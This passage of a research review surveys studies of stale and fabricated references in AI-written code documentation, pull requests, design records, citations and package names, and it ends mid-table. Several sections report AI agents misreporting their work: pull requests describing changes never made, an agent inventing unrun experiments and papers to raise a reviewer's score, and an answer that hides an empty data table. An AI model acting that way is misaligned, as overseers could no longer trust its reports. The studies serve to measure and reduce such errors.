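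Of the stale claims whose removal date Ghimire and Damian could identify, half had gone stale within 20 days of being written. They suggest that teams may still be reorganising the code when they write the file. The short observation period also lowers this median, because researchers who follow a claim for 50 days can't see it go stale on day 200. For the same reason, the rate of about 1% of claims a month may not hold over several years.

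Developers also differ greatly in how often they revise these files. dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, found that 24 of 100 popular projects had never changed their context file after creating it, although all 24 projects had continued to change. In Ghimire and Damian's larger collection, 38% of files had never changed after creation. *Agent READMEs* (2025) found that developers had revised 67.0% of files for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, across several commits. Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of files were never modified. These samples differ too much to give one rate, and an edit does not show that anyone checked the references.

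*Superintelligent Software Engineering* found that files left unchanged through more of the project's commits did not have more unresolved references, which suggests that neglect is not the main cause of missing paths. Ghimire and Damian's history offers a likely explanation, since most of the paths their program couldn't find had been missing from the beginning.

Coding agents often change code without updating the documentation. *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* puts the rate at 63.2%, based on 29,669 pull requests that five agents wrote between December 2024 and August 2025. The rate was 55.2% for new features and 77.5% for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). Refactoring often involves moving and renaming things, so agents updated documentation least often in the work most likely to break a reference.

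Some of the missing documentation updates have innocent explanations. An internal reorganisation may need no change to the documentation, and the study counted only separate documentation files, so an agent that updated every code comment would still appear to have documented nothing. The study also counted an unrelated line in a change log as an update, which could overstate how often agents updated documentation. The researchers had no comparable data on human pull requests and don't claim that agents are worse.

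The researchers found that when an agent had changed a code file without touching the documentation, a later pull request updated documentation alongside that file within 90 days in only 24% of cases. When the original change had included documentation, the figure was 48%. Part of the difference arises because some projects document more than others, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared files within the same project.

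### Rules that were false when someone wrote them

A sentence can be false even when the file path it cites is correct. Many context files contain rules about which parts of a program may depend on which others. One project's file forbids business code from importing the standard library package `encoding/json`, but 107 imports in that code already broke the rule when the author wrote it.

Ghimire and Damian found 184 such rules that a program could test. The program flagged 51 as broken on the day the author wrote them, and the researchers' review confirmed 33, or 18% of the total. Most of the other flags came from exceptions the program had missed or rules it had misread. The true number may be higher, because five of 40 passing rules checked by hand were also broken.

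In 26 of the 33 confirmed cases, all the offending code was older than the project's first context file. The authors were often describing a design they wanted. A few said so, for example by noting that the team was phasing out an old library, but most stated the goal as if the code already met it. Such a rule looks the same to a newcomer or an agent as one the code already follows.

These rules are closer to unsupported references than to dangling ones, because the folders and libraries they name exist but the code contradicts what the rules state. Of the rules, 18% were false from the start, compared with about 1.3% of paths, though the sample of rules is small and comes from only 115 projects. A check that every path in a document resolves would not have caught these false rules.

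### Files that began with an agent

About a quarter of the context files in Ghimire and Damian's collection had a visible sign of a coding agent in their first commit, such as a line naming Claude as co-author. The program failed to find 4.9% of the paths in those files and 5.5% of the paths in the rest. This is mildly reassuring, because if agents were inventing paths on a large scale, the first figure should be clearly higher.

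The comparison doesn't settle whether AI authorship matters, because the second group also contains files that agents wrote. dos Santos and colleagues describe how a developer can type a command, usually `/init`, that makes the agent inspect the project and write the first version of the file. If the developer then commits the file without crediting the agent, it looks like human work. Elsewhere in their data, Ghimire and Damian found a trace of agent involvement in three of 53 commits that their method had classed as having none. Hidden agent work would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

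The 4.9% and 5.5% figures are also raw rates, and Ghimire and Damian did not estimate how many of the missing paths in each group were genuine errors. If half were genuine in the files with an agent trace and 35% in the others, the error rates would be about 2.5% and 1.9%, and the order would reverse. A difference of that size in the share of genuine errors is plausible, since the share was 42% for context files as a whole and 29% for READMEs.

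The first commit also does not show who wrote each line. A developer may have corrected an agent's draft before committing it, or an agent may have added paths months later to a file that a person began. Ghimire and Damian also recorded the commit in which each false dependency rule appeared, which allows a second, weaker comparison. Nine of the 33 rules (27%) came from commits with an agent trace. This is close to the share of context files whose first commit had one, but 33 rules are too few to rule out a sizeable difference in either direction.

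## Studies of what AI tools write about code: comments, change descriptions and design decisions

When a coding agent opens a pull request, there is less doubt about who wrote the text than with a context file, and anyone can compare the description's claims with the attached code. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) did so in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* for 23,247 pull requests that five agents submitted to popular public projects.

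### Scoring a description against the code

Their program gives each pull request three marks between 0 and 1. The scope mark depends on whether the length of the description suits the amount of changed code. The file mark depends on whether the kinds of file it mentions, such as tests or documentation, are among those changed. The task mark depends on whether the wording fits the type of work, such as a bug fix. The score is

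0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file + 0.3 × task

and the program flags anything below 0.61 as highly inconsistent. Suppose an agent working on the payments program writes that it raised the retry limit and added tests, but it changed no test file. If the file mark is 0 and the other two are 1, the score is 0.6, just low enough to flag. A zero for scope or task alone leaves 0.7, which passes. A description that gives the wrong retry limit, or cites a decision record that nobody wrote, could still score 1.0, because none of the marks depends on such details.

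The program flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7%:

| Agent | Pull requests | Flagged | Accepted if flagged | Accepted otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 234 (8.7%) | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 682 | 31 (4.5%) | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 2 (0.9%) | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 128 (0.8%) | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 11 (0.4%) | 45.5% | 58.3% |

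To test the score, two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned, and counted only the misaligned ones as errors. About 74% of the pull requests the program flagged were misaligned (precision 0.742), and it flagged about 55% of all the misaligned ones (recall 0.548). These rates would fit 31 flagged pull requests, 23 of them flagged correctly, and 19 missed.

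The validation shows that the score finds real mismatches and misses many others, but it doesn't establish how common they are. Applying these figures to the full collection, about 301 of the 406 flags would be genuine, and if those were 55% of all misaligned pull requests, the total would be about 550, or 2.4% instead of 1.7%. But Gong and colleagues stratified the sample by agent, task and score, and it underrepresents unflagged pull requests, including misaligned ones. About 5% of the sample fell below the threshold, compared with 1.7% of the full collection. If the 19 misses among the sample's 569 unflagged pull requests were typical, the full collection would contain about 760 more misaligned pull requests, and the misaligned share would be 4.6%. That could be too high if the misses were mostly just above the threshold and the sample had extra cases there. The researchers also chose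 the 0.61 threshold because it worked best on their labelled data, and they accept that this weakens any claim about absolute prevalence.

### Work described but not done

The most common fault was what Gong and colleagues call "phantom changes", where the description lists changes that aren't in the code. The researchers read 974 pull requests, including 374 chosen because the program had flagged them, and judged 432 partially or wholly misaligned. Phantom changes made up 45.4% of those 432, or about 196 pull requests. That is 0.8% of the full collection, which is a minimum because nobody read the other 22,000 or so. Another 22.0% of the 432 left out significant changes, and 18.8% had placeholder or boilerplate text.

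In an audit, a phantom change is like an unsupported reference. If a hazard log cites a pull request containing a phantom change as the fix for a fault, the link works and the description reports the fix, but the program is unchanged.

Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the rest. Much of that gap comes from Copilot, which wrote more than half of the flagged pull requests and had 8 of them accepted. Without Copilot, the figures are about 62% and 83%. Flagging and acceptance were still associated after the researchers controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change.

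This doesn't show that misleading descriptions cause rejection. The paper's advice to reviewers is to check first that the pull request contains any changes, and to be wary of phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Some of the flagged pull requests were probably unfinished, and maintainers would have rejected those even with accurate descriptions. Maintainers did accept 115 flagged pull requests, some of which must have carried a false description into the project's history.

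The findings of a second study of agents' pull requests seem more reassuring. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared 24,014 pull requests by agents with 5,081 by people and concluded that the agents' descriptions were "generally coherent" with their edits. The study used models to convert the descriptions and code into lists of numbers, then measured how similar the lists were. On one such measure, the average similarity was 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for people.

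The two results are compatible. Ogenrwot and Businge included only merged pull requests, which excludes most of those that Gong and colleagues flagged. Similarity is also a weak test of whether a description is true, because "adds a retry limit and tests" closely resembles a change that adds only the retry limit. On the measure with the 0.94 average, even the worst-matched agent description scored 0.72. When Gong and colleagues tried a different similarity model as a detector, it flagged 60% of all pull requests, and about 8% of those flags were correct. The second study adds a human baseline, and by this rough measure agents describe their changes about as well as people do.

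### Are generated comments true?

A comment can describe behaviour that a list of changed files doesn't show, so it is harder to check. In *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution* (Kang, Milliken and Yoo, 2024), three models wrote comments for 180 Java methods (named blocks of code), seeing only the method itself. The researchers checked the 540 comments by hand and found false statements in at least half of StarCoder's, a third of GPT-3.5's and a fifth of GPT-4's.

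They then looked for a way to find such errors automatically by running code:

1. A language model turns the comment into testable claims, such as "when the column key is unknown, the method returns null".
2. It writes three tests for each claim. It sees the method's name and inputs but not its code, so the tests follow the comment.
3. A program runs the tests and scores the comment as passes − w × failures.

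With w set to 100, one failure outweighs 99 passes. In the column key example, the method raised an error instead of returning null, and the failed test exposed the false claim. Rejecting GPT-3.5's low-scoring comments would have removed 46% of the ones that misdescribed behaviour, but also 28% of the accurate ones. This is modest, but none of nine existing techniques, including asking a language model whether the comment matched the code, had any significant relationship with accuracy.

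This method cannot detect some errors. One comment said that a list held every option added with `addOption`, but the relevant classes had no such method. Kang and colleagues call this error "hallucinating reference", and here it would count as a fabricated reference. They excluded such errors and false statements about the developer's intent from most of their detection results, because checking either generally requires outside information.

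A later study of the same version of GPT-3.5 seems to contradict Kang and colleagues' error rate, but the two studies scored comments differently. In *On the Quality of AI-Generated Source Code Comments*, Guelman, Leal and colleagues (2026) rated 415 generated comments against the human originals and found only 2.7% "entirely incorrect". They judged 58.8% at least equivalent to the original, including 27.7% that were better. Kang and colleagues counted a long comment with one false sentence as inaccurate, whereas Guelman and colleagues could give it a middling score. Kang and colleagues also chose methods whose human comments were unusually long.

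Guelman and colleagues also provide a rough baseline for inaccuracy in human comments. Before the comparison, they replaced 6% of the human comments because at least one evaluator considered them inaccurate. They also excluded comments with external links, so the study cannot show whether the links a model writes are real.

### Newer tools, and whether they can search the code

*DocAgent* (Yang, Simoulin and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring how often generated comments contain fabricated references. It reports the share of functions, classes and other code elements named in the comments that existed in the project. When GPT-4o mini was given only the code it was documenting, 61.1% of the names existed. When it worked within a system that could search the rest of the project, 95.7% did. For a second model, the share rose from 68.0% to 88.2%. The exact values are doubtful, because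 the counts printed beside the percentages don't reproduce them and, for two of the systems, include more verified names than extracted ones. The improvement is still plausible, because a model that can't look up a name has to guess it.

Documentation can name code that exists and still describe it incorrectly. *Remember Your Trace* (Bae, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of claims in generated documentation that the source code supported, across 20 Python projects. The share was 81.5% for DeepWiki, a commercial service, and 84.5% for the `/init` command in Claude Code. The paper's own system, which checks each draft against the documentation it has already written and revises drafts that conflict with it, reached 98.3% with GPT-5-mini. A language model judged whether the code supported each claim, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

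Per-claim rates like these can look much better than per-answer rates. *RubberDuckBench* (2026) asked models 15 questions about real code and found that, on average, 58.3% of answers contained any invention. The count was 10 of 15 for OpenAI's o3 and 6 of 15 for Grok 4. Rates are lower for shorter statements. *On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code* (2026) found that 7 of 114 requirements (6.1%) that a model had derived from existing programs described something the program didn't do. Six of the seven came from student work and one from Mattermost, a mature messaging product.

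In one of two case studies at Meta, Gawde, Repantis and colleagues (2026, *Context-as-AI-Service*) asked an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 to review the comments in a file of about 900 lines. The agent could read and search the project's files. It documented five methods that had no comments but didn't flag any existing comment as wrong. With an extra search tool that also matched text by meaning, it found two factual errors. One comment contained a stale reference to a method's old name, and another implied that an object disappears immediately, although the program removes it later.

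In the other case, a series of AI steps wrote a tutorial, and a validation step confirmed 17 claims in it. The tutorial still contained a file-loading address that pointed to no file because it repeated part of the folder path. The validation step passed the address because it looked correctly formed. Gawde and colleagues kept only findings that the ordinary workflow had missed, so the two cases illustrate the problem but give no error rate.

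### Reasons that nobody recorded

The reasons for a design decision often can't be checked against code, as comments and change descriptions can. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions*, collected 100 decisions from online developer discussions in which people had explained their choice. They gave five older models, including GPT-4, the problem and the decision, and asked for the reasons, using three ways of prompting. They then compared each reason the models gave with those in the discussion.

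| Generated reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Matches a recorded reason | 24–28% |
| Correct and helpful, but not recorded | 64–69% |
| Too vague to judge | 4–5% |
| Wrong or misleading | 2–3% |

About three quarters of the stated reasons had no basis in the record, although few of them were wrong. The models recovered 63% to 72% of the reasons that people had given, but added others.

The extra arguments may help an architect who is still weighing a choice. In a decision record, they would falsify the history by presenting good reasons for the decision as the reasons people made it. The test somewhat overstates the problem, because the people in those discussions may have had reasons they never wrote down, and the prompt didn't limit the models to documented ones.

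For a more realistic test, da Silva and Gama (2026), in *GADR*, built a system on Gemini 3.1 Pro that writes decision records from meeting transcripts. It produced 17 records from five meetings, covering about 18 of the 23 decisions that senior architects had identified. But some records contained details that weren't in the transcripts. In one for a student game project, the system wrote that the network should support "500 concurrent connections and 5000+ Daily Active Users", figures it had retrieved from another project's decision record. Elsewhere it cited "93% industry adoption", which nobody had mentioned, and it recorded some tentative ideas as accepted decisions.

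People who had worked on the projects rated the records, and 51 of their 55 ratings called them clear and complete. That question didn't cover accuracy, but 52 of the ratings also agreed with the decision as recorded. Da Silva and Gama don't give a rate for unsupported details, and 17 records would be too few to estimate one precisely.

Retrieval seems to help when the retrieved records come from the same project. *Context Matters* (Gupta, Dhar and colleagues, 2026) examined 750 repositories and found that generated records were more faithful when the model was given earlier records from the project, and that the latest three to five were usually enough.

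Some models leave out the reason for a code change instead of inventing one. *Can LLMs Extract Architectural Design Decisions from Source Code Commits?* (2026) tested whether models could reconstruct decisions from code changes. About two thirds of the outputs were 2 to 10 times as long as the documented decision, and many described what had changed but not why. A maintainer can at least see that the reason is missing and ask someone.

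The reason for a change may also be recorded outside its commit message. In *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026) traced the reasons for 63 changes in five Java projects. One commit message in OkHttp, a networking library, reads only "Dropping ALPN support". The reason, a fault in Android that could crash programs, was in two bug reports and a code comment. Their tool, Argus, finds existing sentences that give a reason and then summarises them. It found 93.2% of the relevant sentences, but only 51.4% of those it selected were relevant. These selection errors are easier to catch than invented reasons, because a reader can check the selected sentence and see that it is irrelevant.

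### Why an invented reason is harder to find

Anyone with access to the project's files and history can check whether `docs/adr/0017-payment-retries.md` ever existed. Now suppose an agent adds a comment saying that the limit of three attempts "avoids overloading the bank's servers". This reason is sensible and fits the code, but so does the real reason in the earlier example, that the bank blocks merchants who try too often. A maintainer who believes the comment may ask the bank about its server capacity, hear that there is plenty, and raise the limit to 10, causing the bank to block the merchant.

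A reason that can't be found in the record isn't necessarily invented, because people also settle things in meetings and private messages. The only conclusive check may be to ask whoever made the decision, and they may have left or forgotten. Automated checking has the same problem, because the reason for a decision is usually outside the code even when the decision itself is visible there. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (Su, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) used four models to check whether projects had followed 980 decision records. The models were accurate when a decision was visible in the code, but less accurate when it depended on information outside the code.

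An invented reason can also hide a fabricated reference. If a comment cites record 0017 and a tool reports that the record is missing, an agent told to fix the warning could write a plausible record under that name. Every link would then work, and later readers would find a document that appears to confirm the comment.

### The missing count

No published study appears to count how often AI-written comments cite documents or decisions that don't exist. The figures from Yang and colleagues come closest, but they cover names in the code, not decision records, test reports or standards. Studies of context files count paths, and studies of invented package names cover software that a program tries to install.

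To count dangling and fabricated references properly, researchers would need comments, change descriptions and decision records whose authorship is known line by line, probably from the agents' own logs. They would also need human-written text from the same projects and months, and the agents' drafts as well as the versions that passed review. They would then extract every reference to a document or decision, including informal ones such as "as agreed in the March review", which a search for file paths would miss.

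For each reference, researchers would look for the target in the project as it stood on the day the author wrote the line, and then in the rest of the project's history. Many targets are in private wikis and issue trackers, so at least some of the projects would have to come from companies that grant access. Readers who don't know who wrote each reference would classify it as valid, stale, fabricated, unsupported or impossible to settle. References to decisions would often be impossible to settle, and leaving them out would make the results look more conclusive than they are.

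If 1% of human references and 2% of AI references were fabricated, researchers would need a sample of about 2,300 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Bad references cluster, so the sample would need to be larger than that and should come from many projects.

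## Experiments on how often models invent references

In an experiment, researchers know that the model wrote each reference and that nobody has corrected it since. They give a language model a prompt, keep everything it writes, and look up each reference. They have mostly studied references to academic papers and software packages, because public databases list both.

### How a model comes to cite something that doesn't exist

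Suppose a programmer asks a model to add a comment explaining why the payments program makes at most three attempts. If the model can't see the project's files, a false reference could arise like this:

1. The request calls for a reason, and many of the comments in the model's training data cite a document for theirs.
2. The model writes `docs/adr/`, a common location for decision records.
3. It has no list of records to copy from, so it completes the path with a likely number and title, such as `0017-payment-retries.md`.
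4. The model continues from the text it has just written, so its next sentence may describe what record 0017 decided.

One cause is partial memory. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, found that all five models studied named parts of the web framework Ember as if they were separate packages, using names of the form `@ember/service`. Ember does have such modules, but ships them only inside its main package. Many real packages have names of this form, so the models had combined a real name with a familiar pattern to name a package that doesn't exist.

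A model may also lack the file or search result it needs. In *From FAIR to AWARE*, Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026) catalogued 28 incidents from four agent systems that their group had built for earth science. In one literature review session, an agent cited 21 DOIs (permanent identifiers for publications), 7 of which weren't in any search result it had seen. These 7 are listed as fabricated in the catalogue, but the entry doesn't give the number that led to real papers, and a model can recall a genuine DOI from training. In another session, the system failed to extract any climate data and still wrote a fluent answer, with no sign to the user that the data table was empty. Kuznetsov and colleagues chose the incidents as illustrations and warn readers not to infer rates from them.

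Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in *LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation*, which tested six older models on 230 tasks from real Python projects. Some of the resulting code called undefined functions or relied on missing data and configuration files. The researchers list failure to account for the rest of the project as one of four likely causes. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that far more of the names in generated comments were real when the model could search the project.

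Old training data is another cause. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, found that all 16 models they tested invented Python package names more often, by about 10% on average, when a question concerned something that had become popular in the past year. The models rarely recommended packages that had since been deleted, which is another possible effect of old data. Of 76,489 false Python names, only 133 (0.17%) belonged to packages that the researchers could identify as deleted, and nearly all the rest were fabricated.

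Finally, a model may add a reference because the answer would look incomplete without one. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, suggests that training a model to be as helpful as possible may encourage this, though the study didn't test the idea. Spracklen and colleagues asked four models whether package names were valid, and three were right more than 75% of the time, even about names they had produced themselves. This is some indirect evidence that ignorance isn't the whole explanation, because these models had written false names that they could often recognise as false.

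### Experiments that nobody ran

The clearest example of pressure to look complete comes from *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025), which describes an AI system that takes a published paper and its code, tries to improve the method, and writes a paper on the results. A model then reviews the draft, and a writing agent revises it in response to the review.

When the reviewer complained about too few ablation studies, which remove or change one part of a method to see what it contributes, the agent often added ablation studies that nobody had run, and the review score went up. The reviewer saw only the paper, so it could not compare the new results with the experiment files.

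The researchers found that explicitly telling the agent not to invent data or results wasn't enough on its own. Giving it a detailed, well-organised summary of every experiment that had taken place worked better, presumably because the agent then had something true to add. The three papers they selected for release still described minor experiments that never happened.

The agent also sometimes added nonexistent papers to its bibliography during revision. To prevent this, Miyai and colleagues made it fetch each new reference from Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, and cite only from a file of verified entries. None of the three selected papers cited a nonexistent work, but some cited real papers in irrelevant contexts because the agent had worked from abstracts.

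Miyai and colleagues don't report how often any of this happened. But a drafting agent could be in the same position if an assessor asks for more evidence about the press's stopping times. If TR-88 is the only test report, the agent might cite a TR-89 that doesn't exist.

### Ten models and 69,557 citations

Naser tested ten models without search tools on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate and environmental science, biomedicine, and language technology and AI. Naser asked for influential papers in some prompts and recent ones in others, and ran each prompt three times. The instructions were to list at least eight papers and cite only those the models were confident existed. Other prompts included a list of papers to choose from.

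A program searched three databases for each citation and scored the best match out of 100:

60 × title overlap + 20 × author overlap + 20 × year agreement

Title overlap is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of different words across both. In the main results, Naser counts any citation that scores below 80 as hallucinated. Suppose a model gives the right authors and year but replaces two words of an eight-word title. The titles share six words out of ten, and the score is 36 + 20 + 20 = 76. The citation counts as hallucinated, although a reader could probably find the paper.

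Naser also reported results with a threshold of 65:

| Model | Citations | Scored below 80 | Scored below 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 3,293 | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 8,471 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8,105 | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7,824 | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6,802 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 7,976 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
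| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7,745 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8,952 | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

Across all models, the lower threshold reduces the rate from 41.7% to 17.4%. It also better indicates whether a paper exists. Naser had another model search the web for a sample of the citations, and it found 71 of the 75 that had scored between 65 and 79.

Naser's breakdown of the low scores helps to separate invented works from real works with wrong details:

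| Score | Naser's interpretation | Share of all citations |
|---|---|---|
| 80 or more | Confirmed | 58.3% |
| 65–79 | Probably a real paper | 24.3% |
| 50–64 | Corrupted version of a real title | 12.9% |
| 30–49 | Loosely inspired by real work | 2.0% |
| Below 30 | Outright fabrication | 2.5% |

The scores measure resemblance, though, and an invented title made of stock phrases can resemble a real one, so some of the 12.9% are probably invented papers. The share of fabricated references is likely between 2.5% and 17%, a wide range for such a large study.

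At the stricter threshold, the rate was 26.6% for language technology and AI and 50.1% for structural engineering. Naser's explanation is that much of the AI literature is free online, whereas structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals. All ten models also did worse when asked for recent papers (74.1%) than for influential ones (55.0%).

Both figures are above the overall 41.7%, so the remaining citations must have had a much lower rate. Those citations probably came from the prompts that supplied a list of real papers. If so, the model rates in the table include citations that the models copied, and the models' rates from memory alone were higher. The table could understate GPT-5-mini's rate in particular, because it produced few citations in total.

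Naser also ran a control in which the prompt asked the models to explain the same topics and told them not to cite anything. None of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation, and Naser concludes that prompts induce fabrication and that it is not an intrinsic tendency. But the control shows only that the models followed the instruction. It doesn't show what they do when a prompt neither requests nor forbids citations, which is how most requests for a design document would be written.

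Newer models were not always better. At the stricter threshold, OpenAI's small model improved from 45.3% with GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% with GPT-5-mini, while Anthropic's got worse, from 48.8% with Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% with Haiku 4.5. At the lower threshold, OpenAI's model also improved and Anthropic's also got worse, but both changes were smaller.

### Real papers with wrong details

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, studied errors in the details of references to real papers. They gave three models with web search the title and first author of each of 931 papers, and asked for an entry in BibTeX, a common bibliography format. They checked up to nine details of each entry, including the year, page numbers and DOI. Because every paper existed, the experiment couldn't measure how often models invent whole works.

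Of the details, 83.6% were correct, 10.1% were missing, and 1.8% were invented. Another 1.0% belonged to a different paper or the wrong version of the same one, and the rest were partly right. Of the entries, 50.9% had no errors. In two thirds of the others, only one or two details were wrong. Just 14 of the 1,372 faulty entries had three or more details from the wrong source.

| | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
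|---|---|---|---|
| Correct details, all papers | 81.4% | 80.4% | 88.9% |
| Correct details, popular papers | 91.7% | 93.4% | 93.1% |
| Correct details, recent papers | 56.9% | 54.7% | 83.4% |
| Entries with no errors | 46.1% | 53.0% | 53.6% |

A reader can usually find a paper despite a wrong page number in the reference, but a wrong DOI may lead nowhere or to a different paper. DOIs were correct in 75.5% of cases, and in about two thirds of the others the DOI was missing.

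The models searched the web for 97.4% of entries, so the study has no proper comparison with models that didn't search. Rao and Callison-Burch take the poor results for recent papers as a sign that the models relied heavily on memory even with search available. That is probably part of the explanation, but search engines may also have indexed the newest papers poorly. GPT-5's accuracy on AI papers fell from 59.7% for 2025 to 34.6% for 2026, although its training data ended before either year. The researchers attribute this drop to indexing.

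They also tested clibib, a tool that retrieves a paper's official record. When GPT-5 and Claude could call the tool while writing, the share of correct details rose from 80.9% to 85.3%, but 4.8% of the details that had been right became wrong. A separate revision step, in which each of the three models compared its finished entry with the official record, worked better. It raised the share of correct details from 83.6% to 91.5% and the share of error-free entries from 50.9% to 78.3%, and only 0.8% of correct details became wrong.

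The benefit in ordinary use may be smaller. In the revision step, the program usually looked up the record with the correct paper's web address or DOI, which a writer with a faulty reference may not have. The researchers had also used clibib to compile much of the answer key, so it had an advantage in the scoring.

### Names of software packages

A package is a bundle of reusable code that a programmer installs by name from a public registry. The name works like a reference because it must match an existing package. Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. They collected package names from the install commands in the code and asked each model which packages the code or the task needed. They compared the names with the registries' lists from January 2024.

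Of 2.23 million package names the models generated, 440,445 (19.7%) didn't exist. The average rate of nonexistent names was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. These models are now several generations old.

The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced a false name and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases, the same false name came back every time, and in 39% it never came back. Different models mostly invented different names, and 81% of the distinct false names were produced by no more than one model.

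Churilov repeated the experiment in April 2026 with five newer models and the same questions, but took package names only from the code and install commands in the answers:

| Model | False names, share of package mentions | Answers with at least one false name |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
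| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

The rate per answer is lower than the rate per mention because many answers name no package. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, refused or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts. In a document with many references, the rate per document is higher than the rate per reference.

The gap between open and commercial models had disappeared, at least for the one open model in the study. But none of the five models had a lower rate than GPT-4 Turbo had in 2024. This comparison is rough because the two studies collected names differently and the newer models' training data may have included the published questions.

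The checking method also affects these rates. Churilov's first versions reported rates of 4.62% to 6.10%, based on old package lists. For the November 2026 version, Churilov checked the live registries and removed several kinds of false alarm, which lowered every rate by about a fifth. The largest group of false alarms was correct code that imports a package under a name different from its registered one. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found an average rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, some of them very small. Counting modules that come with Python as false packages would have raised that figure to 32.3%.

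Supplying real package names makes models invent fewer, but doesn't stop them entirely. In the same study, retrieving relevant information before the model answered cut the 24.7% rate to 11.5%. Spracklen and colleagues got a larger improvement for one DeepSeek model, from 16.1% to 2.7%, by training it further on answers with valid names, but its score on a standard coding test fell by about half, from 51.4% to 25.3%.

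An attacker can register a package name that models often invent and fill the package with malware. People do install packages with such names. Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, describes a harmless one that drew 30,000 downloads in three months.

### Why the same false name keeps coming back

False package names recur much more often than false citations seem to. In Churilov's data, all five models invented the same 104 names, which made up fewer than 5% of the distinct false names but 42% of all false mentions. Naser found instead that citations were more likely to be confirmed if they recurred. The program confirmed 88.9% of the citations that a model gave in at least two of three runs, compared with 28.6% of those it gave in only one. The true difference may be smaller if these figures include papers from the supplied lists, which were real and likely to recur.

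The difference may arise because a paper's title is long, so a model can get it wrong in many ways, while a package name is short and follows a convention. File paths and report numbers are also short and conventional. If they behave like package names, an engineer who asks the model again, or a second model, may get the same false reference and take the agreement as confirmation.

### From a test prompt to an engineering document

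The newest model in these experiments dates from March 2026, and no comparable study of late-2026 models appears to have been published. Naser left out the most capable models available at the time, and neither Naser nor Churilov gave the models search tools. The rates they measured are therefore for older models working from memory, not for a current coding agent that can list a project's files.

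The prompts are also unlike engineering work. Few engineers ask for eight papers on a topic, and a model given a quota may fill the last few places with guesses. On the other hand, a model may be able to reproduce a reference to a famous paper or a popular package from its training data, but it can't do this for a manufacturer's private test report. If the agent drafting the press's safety case doesn't have TR-88 in front of it, any report number it writes is a guess. The experiments therefore don't show whether the rates for public papers are too high or too low for engineering records.

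These rates also describe output that no one has reviewed, and the share of invented references that review would remove depends on their kind. An invented package usually causes an error the first time someone tries to install it, unless an attacker has registered the name, but an invented test report causes no error and can stay in a safety case until someone asks for a copy.

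## Audits of nonexistent citations in published research

An outsider can check whether a cited paper exists far more easily than whether a test report does, and the answer rarely changes. Researchers can run the same check on papers from before 2023, when few authors wrote with AI, to see how many references fail because of ordinary error. No other kind of reference has such good data on how many false ones reach readers.

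### Estimating the excess over ordinary error

Zhao and colleagues took their 111 million references from four collections: arXiv; bioRxiv, a preprint server for biology; SSRN, which mainly holds working papers in social science and law; and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. The papers date from January 2020 to August 2025. The researchers narrowed down the references in four steps:

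1. A program searched for each title in two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and allowed for small differences in wording. It matched 95.1% of the references.
2. A language model removed entries that didn't look like academic references, which left 2.33% unmatched.
3. The researchers extracted the remaining titles again, more carefully, and repeated the search. This left 1.54%.
4. They looked up the rest in Google Scholar, and accepted a title if it had a clear match there or if several papers cited it consistently.

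Some references failed all four steps even in 2020, because no database lists everything and software misreads some titles. The failure rate stayed fairly level until late 2022 and then rose sharply. Zhao and colleagues count only the increase above the earlier rate as hallucinated. If 5 references in 1,000 failed before 2023 and 9 in 1,000 failed in 2025, they would estimate that 4 in 1,000 were hallucinated, without knowing which 4 of the 9.

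They estimate 146,932 hallucinated citations for 2025, assuming that the trends up to August continued to the end of the year. They also give a rate and a count for August, and dividing one by the other gives the approximate number of references behind them:

| Collection, August 2025 | Estimated rate | Estimated count | Implied references |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 | 860,000 |
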